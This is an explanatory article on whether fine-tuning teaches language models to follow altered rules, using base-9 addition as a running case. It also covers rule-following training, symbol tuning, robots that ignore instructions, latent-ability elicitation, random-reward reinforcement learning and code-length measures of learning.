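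In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy dropped most when the model no longer copied the program's lines as it worked. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference and sometimes helped. Models trained without the program in the prompt could still recite it, so they must have memorised it during fine-tuning. A model trained with the program in its prompt may have memorised it too, and may no longer need to read it.

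This would be easy to test, because 10 appears in only two of the program's calculations, those for the written digit and the carry. Changing both 10s to 9s makes it a program for base 9, in which 27 + 65 is 103. A model that follows its prompt would answer 103, while one that recites the original program from memory would answer 92. The test would distinguish a model that can follow rules in general from one that has learnt a single program thoroughly, which accuracy on longer sums cannot do.

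### Training on many rules at once

A model can't rely on memorisation if the program in the prompt is different each time. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Task*, extended rule-following fine-tuning to a collection of tasks and tested the model on tasks it had not been trained on. The published version has 86 tasks. An earlier version, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025), describes the experiments in detail and has 88 tasks, 76 for training and 12 for testing.

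Most of the tasks come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In one test task, the model repeatedly adds up the digits of a number until one digit is left. In another, it moves all the zeros in a list to the end. Each task has a measure of length, such as the number of digits or list items, and each prompt contains a program that solves the task.

The researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights in two stages. The first stage used the training tasks, with inputs of length 1 to 15. The second was a brief fine-tuning on one new task, with 5,000 examples of length 1 to 5. The researchers then tested the models on that task at lengths 6 to 30. For comparison, they put other copies of the models through the second stage only.

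Both model sizes benefited from the first stage. The larger model lost little accuracy even at length 30, and Hu and colleagues report that it scored 95% on 30-digit addition, a task left out of its first-stage training. Two reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 72% and 32%. This comparison favours the fine-tuned model, which had just practised thousands of short additions in a format designed for long ones. Comparing copies with and without the first stage is fairer, because both had the same practice on the new task.

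The errors suggest what the first stage taught. Models trained without it often repeated a program's loop the wrong number of times, either stopping early or continuing until they ran out of space. Models trained with it miscounted by less. Keeping track of a loop is useful in nearly every program, and this skill evidently carried over from one task to another. It is a narrower skill than being able to follow any rule a prompt might contain.

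Practice with longer inputs carried over in a similar way. The models had practised only short inputs in the new task, but had practised inputs of up to 15 items in other tasks, so only inputs of more than 15 items were longer than any they had practised. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on a longer, related task can let a model handle longer inputs in a task where it has seen only short ones. Success on longer inputs may therefore depend on practice in other tasks, as success on new sums depends on practice with similar ones.

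The experiment most relevant to altered rules left out the second stage. Hu and colleagues wrote 22 short pieces of code, such as "reverse the list" or "remove the first item if it is even", and combined them at random into 100,000 training problems, each with its own rule. They also replaced the names of the lists with random letters. The model had to read each program, because it could rarely predict what one would do from what it had learnt about another. After training on these problems together with the ordinary tasks, the model saw one worked example of a new task and solved further cases with no change to its weights. It did much better on the LeetCode tasks than the original model with the same prompt.

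The researchers also checked whether the models had only learnt to handle certain lines of code. For the digit-adding task, they replaced the program with numbered instructions in English, which shared no lines of code with the earlier training. The smaller model, which had practised code in the first stage, still did better on lengths from 12 to 30 than a copy that had skipped that stage. This result comes from a single task.

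These results show broader transfer than the earlier experiments with one task, but the new rules were still of a familiar type. Eight of the 12 test tasks came from the same website as 66 of the 76 training tasks, and all of them required the model to step through a list or number. The rules also agreed with what the tasks normally mean. A program that moves zeros to the end of a list doesn't conflict with a model's habits, as a program called "add" that carries at nine would. The experiments show that practice with many rules helps a model follow new ones when it has no strong habit of giving a different answer.

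### Practice with arbitrary labels

A habit did interfere in an experiment on classification. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts that replaced the usual labels with meaningless ones. A prompt might label favourable reviews "foo" and hostile ones "bar" without explaining the task. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, and the model could learn their meanings only from the examples.

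The training used 22 datasets and about 30,000 labels, and took at most a few thousand updates. The test used other datasets and labels. When the labels were arbitrary and there were no instructions, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. Since the labels were new, the models must have become better at learning a mapping from examples.

The training also helped with quite different tasks. In one test, the model was given four lists of numbers before and after a change, such as the removal of the last item, and had to make the same change to a new list. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 11.1 for the one with 62 billion and only 3.6 for the one with 540 billion. The models had been trained only to sort pieces of text into classes, so of all the transfer results discussed here, this one comes from the test least like the training.

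Reversed labels were harder, and instruction-tuned models had mostly failed to follow them in earlier experiments. Wei and colleagues trained the models on labels without meaning and never on reversed ones, so this tests transfer to labels with the wrong meaning. Average accuracy on reversed labels rose by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points for the three model sizes.

These gains started from far below chance, and the researchers acknowledge that the final average was not significantly better than random guessing. A model that sorts 84% of reviews correctly by the ordinary rule scores 16% if it keeps using that rule after the labels are swapped. Guessing instead would raise its score to 50%, a gain of 34 points. On average, then, the training stopped the models from using the ordinary rule but didn't reliably get them to apply the swapped one. On three of the datasets, the models scored well above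 chance, so there they followed the swapped labels.

The larger models could still apply the ordinary rule after the training. With the usual labels and instructions, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.5% for the 62-billion-parameter model and from 82.2% to 84.4% for the largest. It fell from 63.9% to 57.6% for the smallest, which the researchers think may mean the training had overridden some of its earlier knowledge.

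Another risk is that a model trained only on departures from the usual rule might learn to expect one every time, much as Yamin and colleagues' small models learnt to repeat whatever the premise mentioned.

### Robots that carry out the trained task

Fine-tuning can also make a model less responsive to instructions, as experiments with robots show. Vision-language-action models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks in particular scenes. If each scene always comes with the same task, the model can learn to act on the images and ignore the instruction.

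Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They kept the scenes from an existing benchmark, LIBERO, usually with the same objects, and changed the instruction to another task the robot could carry out there. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three models, with the original tasks in the first two columns of figures and the new ones in the last two.

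| Model | Trained task with its instruction | Trained task with no instruction | New task when instructed to do it | Trained task when instructed to do the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models were far more likely to do the trained task than the one in the instruction. Their high scores on the original benchmark hid this because the scene and the instruction there nearly always called for the same action. Similarly, a model fine-tuned only on base 9 can score perfectly on base-9 questions without using the base stated in the question.

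These scores understate what the models could do, because the trained habit interfered with some tasks they were capable of. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the trained task from one group of tasks and left the instruction unchanged, the average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The habit doesn't explain all the failures, since most attempts still failed with the object gone.

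The researchers could also strengthen the effect of the instruction without further training of the main model. They compute one movement with the instruction, a(with), and one without it, a(without), and then use

a = a(without) + ω · (a(with) − a(without)).

With ω = 1, this is the movement with the instruction. A larger ω exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. If the arm would move 2 cm to the left without the instruction and 4 cm with it, ω = 1.5 gives 5 cm. For π0.5, this method raised average success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separate model trained on images alone supplied the movement without the instruction. Too large an ω made the movements inaccurate.

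Adding a little variety to the training data also helped. With a real robot arm, the researchers used 20 demonstrations of each main task and varied the number for four less common ones. With no demonstrations of the less common tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at them. With one demonstration of each it succeeded in 8, and with two in 22. When the researchers also strengthened the instruction, the figures were 8, 20 and 30. These estimates are rough because each task had only ten attempts. The experiment shows that a few counterexamples may be enough to overcome a strong habit. It doesn't show that the robot would then follow an instruction it had never practised, because the less common tasks were no longer new once the model had seen demonstrations of them.

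### General rule-following or more defaults

These results fit two accounts of what a model learns from practice with varied rules. It may learn to take the rule from the prompt and apply it, whatever the rule is, or it may learn a larger set of procedures and pick the one closest to the stated rule. Both accounts predict good results on rules that resemble the trained ones.

Training on arbitrary labels improved performance on list problems. This is hard to explain by a larger collection of learned procedures, since sorting text into classes doesn't teach a model how to remove the last item of a list. The 100,000 randomly combined programs also support the first account, because few of them could have been worth memorising. But the programs were built from 22 pieces, and a model that has mastered each piece only needs to put them together in the right order. This useful general skill may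 not extend to a piece the model has never seen.

The second account explains the failures more easily. With reversed labels, the average was still near chance. Xie and colleagues' puzzle solvers kept to the usual meaning of "knight" after practising on thousands of puzzles that all used it, and the robots kept to the trained task in each scene. But in the last two cases the rule never varied during training, so they provide little evidence about what a model would learn from varied rules. They do show that training doesn't push a model to read the rule if the rule is always the same.

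The large drop on altered rules in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* suggests that reinforcement learning on ordinary problems does not remove this difficulty. Such training rewards right answers, which the usual rules produce on ordinary problems.

A variation on the missing square could help decide between the two accounts. An experimenter would fine-tune a model on sums in many bases, such as 5 to 9 and 14 to 18, and test it on bases 11, 12 and 13. Every prompt would name the base. If the model had learnt to use the number in the prompt, it should do about as well in the missing bases as in the neighbouring ones, apart from differences in difficulty. If it had only learnt more defaults, accuracy should drop in the missing bases, and the errors should often be correct answers in another base. For 27 + 65 in base 12, where the answer is 90, it might write 103, the answer in base 9, or 92, the answer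 in base 10.

Success in base 11 would not show whether the skill extends beyond number bases. The same model could then take the chess test with knights and bishops swapped, or the programming test with lists indexed from 1, along with the ordinary version of each. Improvement on the altered versions without loss on the ordinary ones would be much better evidence of general rule-following than any score in base 11.

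## Whether fine-tuning exposes an old ability or builds a new one

Suppose a model solves 40% of base-9 sums before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the training brought out an ability the model already had but rarely used, or built a new one. Researchers who looked inside fine-tuned models have mostly found small changes to existing abilities, but nearly all of this evidence concerns default tasks. In the closest experiment on altered conditions, training that rewarded only right answers rarely helped with problems the model had never solved before.

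### What each hypothesis predicts

| | An old ability exposed | A new ability built |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A small change is enough, and undoing it brings the old behaviour back | The change is larger and harder to separate from the rest of the model |
| Data | Far fewer examples than a model without the ability would need | About as many examples as a model without the ability would need |
| Circuits | The same components do the work before and after | Components that had no part in the task take it on |

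Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for the second row. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, so they measure how much a model has to absorb from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's surprise at the i-th training answer just before it trains on it, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. Let L be its average surprise at new answers once training is over. For n examples, the excess description length is

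EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 base-9 sums, and its surprisal falls from 6 bits per answer to 1. If the drop comes after 20 sums, the model has absorbed 20 × 5 = 100 bits. If it comes after 800, the model has absorbed 4,000 bits, which looks much more like learning something new. Some of the early drop may only reflect learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring the ability.

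The "old ability" is also ambiguous in base 9, since it could be either addition in base 9 or a general addition procedure that lacks only the right value for carrying. Supplying that value takes very little information, so even if fine-tuning added little information, we couldn't tell which of the two the model already had.

### Models with known abilities

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a commercial model picked up from its training text. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small models whose abilities they knew. They converted some programs directly into a transformer's weights, and trained other models, with about 3 million weights, on strings of the letters a, b and c.

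One of the trained models' tasks was to count how often a given letter appeared. For some models, only one counting question in a thousand was about b, and the rest were about a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b, using 10,000 updates. They planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by always including exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the a's and add one.

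The models with little prior training in counting b tended to use the shortcut, and did well only on strings where it worked. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small changes per update), removing just 5 to 15 neurons let the models count a again and lowered their accuracy on b. A simple readout trained on the models' intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate disturbed the old ability more.

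Next, they retrained the models to count the letter a. Models that were well practised at counting both letters before fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 updates, and those that had hardly practised b needed about 3,000. A control model that had learnt to count b but never a needed 4,500, and learnt only at the higher learning rate. The models therefore regained the lost ability faster than the control learnt it, but the control took only one and a half times as long as the slowest of them.

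The planted shortcut resembles the late corrections that function induction makes to ordinary sums. If every sum in a base-9 training set carried in both columns, fine-tuning could produce a similar wrapper, because the model could add in base 10 and then add 11, as the base-8 shortcut adds 22.

One of Jain and colleagues' additional experiments came closer to a rule change than counting a different letter, which leaves the rule the same. The prompt asked for the number of a's, but the training answer was the number of b's, so a familiar instruction took on a new meaning. The models still relearned the original meaning faster than the control, and the readout still recovered the number of a's in most settings. If base-9 training works the same way, a model that answers every sum in base 9 may still be computing the decimal answer as an intermediate step.

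In another variation, the models had learned three symbols that all meant "count", and the fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards, the models could no longer count a when given that symbol, but they counted it with perfect accuracy when given either of the other two, provided they had trained on b enough before fine-tuning. A test of whether base 10 survives base-9 training should therefore include decimal sums worded in several different ways.

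Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. Most of these models never fully stopped, but two of the six wrote twists in only 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in its original training. The table shows the percentage of these models' stories that had twists as Jain and colleagues trained them to write twists again.

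| Updates | First fine-tuned model | Second fine-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 44 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

The fine-tuned models were well ahead after 300 updates, but the control had caught up by 3,000. A test only at the end of training would have missed the difference. The figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

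### The same circuit before and after

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger model, Meta's Llama-7B. The prompt listed the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and the model had to say what one of them contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with a low-rank adapter and one without, were right 82% of the time.

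Prakash and colleagues used path patching, the method Ye and colleagues applied to off-by-one addition, and found 72 attention heads that did the task in the original model. Some heads locate the right object in the prompt, others pass on its position, and the rest use that position to fetch the object. When the researchers disabled all other heads, the model still scored 66%. With only the same 72 heads active, the arithmetic-tuned models scored 73% and 72%, while random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

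The researchers then copied the output of the object-fetching heads from the fine-tuned models into the original model. This raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that the fine-tuned heads produce a better version of the same signal. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism without replacing it.

Their results also give some evidence that fine-tuning builds something new. The original 72 heads account for only about 7 of the 16 points gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in the arithmetic-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the original ones, so fine-tuning seems to have enlarged the circuit without changing how it works.

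This was a single ordinary task that Llama-7B could already do fairly well, with no familiar rule to override. The equivalent experiment for base 9 would locate the heads and layers that handle decimal addition and check whether a model fine-tuned on base 9 still depends on them. If disabling them ruined its base-9 sums too, the model would be using its old procedure to add in base 9.

### A switch between the prompt and prior knowledge

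An altered task also requires the model to follow its prompt where the prompt conflicts with what it learnt in training. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where in a model it is determined which of the two the model follows. Their prompts contained a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction to use or ignore it, and a question about the capital of France. The model had to answer London when told to use the statement and Paris when told to ignore it, and was counted as correct only if both answers were right.

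They fine-tuned Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on 2,048 examples of this task. By swapping parts of the computation between prompts, they found that the model took in the instruction in layers 12 to 16 and retrieved the answer later, around layer 24. They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. If h is the model's record at that point and u is a direction of length one, the intervention is

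h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

This replaces h's component along u with a fixed amount c. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 made the model use its prior knowledge. The fine-tuned model got 83% of the pairs right with this adjustment and no written instruction, against 95% with the written instruction.

The direction also worked in a version of Llama-3.1 that had never been trained on the task. That version got 73% of the pairs right this way, far more than with the written instruction. Evidently the model already had the direction, and fine-tuning mainly taught it to set the direction when instructed. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in models from Google and Mistral.

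Some of the tests used altered arithmetic. For example, a model might be told that 5 = 9 and then asked for (5 + 1)/2, which is normally 3 but becomes 5 when 9 replaces 5. After fine-tuning on the factual questions, Llama-3.1 did much worse on these problems than on the factual ones. The models generally did better when the prompt included the whole answer, as in (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only one step.

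That limits what the switch can do for a base-9 sum, where the prompt states a rule and the model has to work out the answer. Turning the switch towards the prompt might stop the model from answering in base 10, but it wouldn't do the addition. It could still help show why the model fails. If right answers replaced the decimal ones, the main obstacle would have been habit. If other wrong answers replaced them, the model would also have trouble carrying out the rule.

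### How little training is enough

If a model already has an ability, a tiny change to its weights should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. By comparison, a rank-8 adapter for one large matrix has 65,536 weights. The pattern held across different kinds of task and model sizes, including for reasoning models.

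These figures are shares of the gap between performance on the same task before and after fine-tuning, not of the gap between a default task and an altered one. But the method would suit altered tasks well, because a few weights can store very little information. Ten 32-bit weights store at most 320 bits, and listing the results of all 162 possible column sums in base 9 takes more than 600. If training ten weights were enough to close the gap in base 9, the model couldn't have stored that table in them and would have to be using something it already had, such as a general procedure for addition.

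*Bits That Count* (2026) applies excess description length to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It reports that exposing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Sometimes a single training example is enough to expose an existing ability. In controlled experiments, the amount of information depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

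### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards seem to be an even stricter test, since they contain no information about the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a model usually writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, any lasting improvement must come from something the model could already do.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported such an improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, favours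 answers the model was already likely to give. For Qwen, these include solutions written like computer code, which tend to be right.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the test problems had been in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On new problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make Qwen models more likely to retrieve memorized answers. If so, the training exposes existing memory of the test rather than an existing ability to reason.

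Part of a gain measured after fine-tuning may also be points that the original model would have scored with a better prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out their usual instruction to put the answer in a box can change their starting score substantially.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because they found gains on newly generated problems. They used copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its original training. Two copies both solved 3.5% of the synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%, so the starting scores didn't show how much each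 copy could learn.

They then trained two copies of the model on the same written answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy, from the end of general training, started at 2.5%. The later copy, which had also trained briefly on more selected data, started at 13.5%. Over 16 runs with answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained an average of 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the copies themselves.

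The best single run took the later copy from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain from training on those answers, which the earlier copy had written, was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, which brings back some of the information that random rewards are meant to exclude. Average performance is the safer figure, and Mao and colleagues use it in their formal definition of what a model can reach.

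Another of their experiments suggests that some of the gain may come from format. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and write the answer on a marked line. One copy of OLMo-2 scored 20.5% on real problems before this training and 68.5% in its best run. When they removed the instruction as well, it never scored above 23%. Since the training contained no problems to solve, the model may have learnt mainly to write out its steps and mark its answers clearly.

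These experiments all concern ordinary mathematics. If random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, they might hurt performance on an altered task such as base-9 addition, where the model may tend to add in base 10. An improvement in base 9 would therefore be stronger evidence of a latent ability than one in ordinary mathematics, and memorised decimal answers couldn't explain it.

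### Training where the usual formula fails

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, trained models on problems with changed conditions. They wrote problems about 72 physical relationships, mostly from atmospheric science, in which changing one quantity makes the standard formula invalid. For example, the extra heating from a small rise in carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the rise. Applying the same proportion to a doubling from 280 parts per million gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

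Accuracy fell by 13 to 57 points when the standard formula no longer applied. Most counterfactual tasks keep the same procedure and change one value, but these problems often require a different formula. The replacement formula is also real physics, so it may have appeared in the model's training data.

Ran and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and checked beforehand what each model could do. Qwen3-8B had failed in all 1,280 attempts at the changed problems for 14 of the relationships, and Qwen3.5-9B for 5. Training repaired only 3 of these 19. The reason is partly mechanical. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and it learns nothing from them unless some are right and some are wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of such a mixture is

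1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸,

which is about 4% when p is 0.5% and 57% when p is 10%. Qwen3-8B learnt all 10 relationships for which more than 10% of its attempts had been right, but only 6 of the 32 for which fewer than 0.5% had. With random rewards, its accuracy on a separate collection of problems barely changed, so Shao and colleagues' effect did not appear here.

Training on a few worked examples first often enabled reinforcement learning to teach relationships it had failed to teach alone. Ran and colleagues took 17 such relationships and, in each of two runs, randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four examples. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B had learnt 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. One example raised average accuracy to only 3.3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. A repetition with another model gave a result in the same direction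 but was too small to be conclusive.

Neither hypothesis explains this result on its own. The model could already use the right formula, since it wrote the examples itself when given that formula, but it lacked the step from the problem to the formula. The examples taught it enough of that step for reinforcement learning to strengthen. For tasks with an altered rule, this suggests checking how often a model answers correctly over many attempts before choosing a remedy. Rewards alone may be enough if it sometimes succeeds, but if it never does, it probably needs examples first.

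Models kept the old skill when they learnt the new one. In the 166 cases where a model learnt to solve the changed problems, its accuracy on the ordinary version never fell by more than 10 points. But the training included both versions, and a model could have adopted one formula that works for both. The logarithmic formula, for example, also gives nearly the right answer for a small rise in carbon dioxide. No such formula covers both base 9 and base 10, so a model trained on both would have to learn when to use each.

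## What fast recovery shows about general competence

If a model regains most of its lost accuracy after a handful of examples, that is good evidence that it already had something useful for the altered task. It is weaker evidence that the model had a general procedure, because a memorised version of the altered rule, a shortcut or a set of separate skills could produce an equally fast recovery.

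### The argument from fast recovery

For addition in base 9, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding correctly in base 9 requires the general procedure for column addition, with 9 as the value at which a column overflows.
2. A few solved sums contain too little information to teach that procedure.
3. The model adds correctly in base 9 after a few solved sums.
4. Therefore, the model already had the general procedure.

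The argument is valid, but GPT-4's results from 2023 give some reason to doubt its premises. One worked example almost closed GPT-4's gap in base 8 but not in base 9. If GPT-4 had the general procedure, it should have recovered about as quickly in base 9, since only one number in the procedure changes. GPT-4 more likely knew base 8 in particular.

### Right answers without the general procedure

The first premise fails if a model can get the sums right another way. The shortcut of always adding 11 to the decimal answer works when both columns carry, which happens in 39% of the two-digit sums whose answers differ between bases 9 and 10. This shortcut could therefore explain a recovery to 40%, but not one to 95%.

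Shortcuts are a particular problem for this argument because they are quick to learn. "Add 11" requires learning only one number, while the real procedure also requires learning when to carry. Jain and colleagues' wrappers, small additions to an old ability that were easy to remove, are another example. We would expect a shortcut to produce very fast recovery, so speed alone isn't evidence against one. The test has to include sums where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

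A model might also have learnt base 9 separately, from school exercises and web pages about number bases. It would then have memorised one procedure for base 10 and another for base 9, and would use the examples only to choose between them. Its base-9 answers would all be right, even on long sums with difficult carries, but it would have no general procedure for a base it had never seen.

### How much a few examples can teach

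The second premise depends on how much information an example contains. Two-digit sums in base 9 have 143 possible answers, so a correct answer supplies about 7 bits. Eight bare answers therefore supply about 56 bits, far less than the 600 or more needed to list the column sums of base 9. Eight problems also show at most eight of the 81 possible digit pairs in the units column. A model that adds correctly after eight examples can't simply be storing each column sum as it appears.

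But a model that already has the parts of the procedure needs much less information. Suppose it can add two digits, compare the result with nine, subtract nine, carry one and move to the next column, but has never done these things in sequence. Five steps can go in 120 orders, so picking the right one takes just under 7 bits, about as much information as a single answer contains. A few examples might then be enough for the model to assemble an ability it never had as a whole. Something similar happened in Ran and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-8B could use the right formula but needed examples to learn how to get from the problem to the formula.

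A few examples are also enough to choose among complete procedures, as Donoway and colleagues explain. Suppose a model can add in every base from 8 to 12 but doesn't know which one the user wants. One solved sum identifies the base if the answer would be different in each, since choosing among five bases takes only 2.3 bits. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit about the rule on average. Donoway and colleagues say it can supply many, which is possible if the learner thought that label very unlikely.

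They also preview a supporting experiment, in which teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. So models that already have a skill learn related tasks faster, although this doesn't show that every model that learns quickly already had the skill.

The second premise is therefore plausible only for a model that starts with nothing relevant. For a language model, we can conclude only that it already had the procedure or most of its parts. Testing the original model many times can help show which it had. The small reasoning model that seldom solved base-7 additions at the first attempt but nearly always did within 32 must have been able to combine the steps before any further training. If a model never succeeds in hundreds of attempts and then learns from eight examples, it probably learned to combine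 them during training.

### Measuring speed by code length

The third premise contains the word "few", which needs a precise meaning. One could count the examples a model needs to reach 90% accuracy, but the choice of 90% is arbitrary, and the count ignores how the model did along the way. Online code length avoids both problems. It is the sum from which excess description length is calculated, the model's total surprise at the answers just before it trains on each one:

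code length = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ).

Here xᵢ is the i-th problem, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probability the model assigns after training on the first i − 1 examples.

The name comes from a way of sending data. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same problems and identical copies of an untrained model, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, in which probable answers take fewer bits. Both then train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical, and Alice sends the next one. The code length is the total number of bits she sends. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses a version that sends the answers in blocks, where the first block takes as many bits as it would with pure guessing.

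For example, suppose two models each train on 64 base-9 sums. An answer takes 7 bits to encode while a model is guessing and 0.1 bits once it has learnt the rule and gives the right answer a probability of 93%. The first model learns the rule after 8 examples and the second after 48.

| Model | Cost while guessing | Cost after learning | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns after 8 examples | 8 × 7 = 56 | 56 × 0.1 = 5.6 | 61.6 |
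| Learns after 48 examples | 48 × 7 = 336 | 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 | 337.6 |
| Never learns | 64 × 7 = 448 | 0 | 448 |

The first two models would have the same accuracy on a test after training, but the second needs more than five times as many bits. Subtracting the 0.1 bits per answer that even the trained model needs leaves 55.2 bits for the first model and 331.2 for the second. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this excess as the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. On a graph of bits per answer against number of examples, the excess is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

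Several practical details can distort the result. If a model strongly favors decimal answers, its first answers can take more bits to encode than guesses would. For example, if it gives the decimal answer a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 142 answers, the right answer takes 13.8 bits. If the model updates its weights only after every eight examples, it gives the first eight answers before any learning, so no model that starts by guessing could score below 61.6 bits in this example. The order of the examples also affects the total, so an experimenter should average over several orders. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, which leaves out the bits needed to learn its format.

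They also describe a sign of existing ability that needs no threshold. As the training set grows, the information the model absorbs per example falls steadily if the model already has the ability, but rises at first if the ability is new. The rise occurs because the early examples become useful only once the model has seen enough of the others. They report this difference for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

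An experimenter can also measure code length for demonstrations by putting all 64 solved sums into one prompt and recording the probability that the model gives to each answer, given the solved sums before it. The experimenter can then use the same measure to compare prompting with fine-tuning.

### Controls

A total of 61.6 bits is hard to interpret by itself. Even the slower model in the example can't have been storing column sums one at a time, because 48 random problems show only about 45% of the digit pairs in the units column. To decide whether a model learnt quickly because it already knew how to add, we have to compare it with learners that didn't know how to add beforehand.

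One such learner is an untrained model, which has the same design and is taught base 9 in the same way but starts from random weights. If it learnt as quickly, the original training could not explain the speed. Hu and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained Llama-2 on base-9 sums, and the pretrained version did much better. But this control is easy to beat, because an untrained model starts with no information about digits. The comparison shows that the original training helped, but not which part of it helped.

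An arbitrary rule makes a stricter control. The idea comes from research on probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word from a language model's internal representations. If a probe can identify nouns and verbs, the representations might contain that information, or the probe might have learnt to identify them during its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so only the probe could learn them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

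Voita and Titov ran this control on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 labels and about 950,000 training words. The table compares the real labels with the random ones at each layer, giving accuracy in per cent and code length in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
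| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took 75% more bits to learn. Judged by accuracy alone, this layer would seem to contain nothing special about grammar. In layer 1, the difference in accuracy was under six points, while the code for the random labels was more than five times as long. A learner with enough data can eventually memorise almost anything, and code length includes the bits needed to do so.

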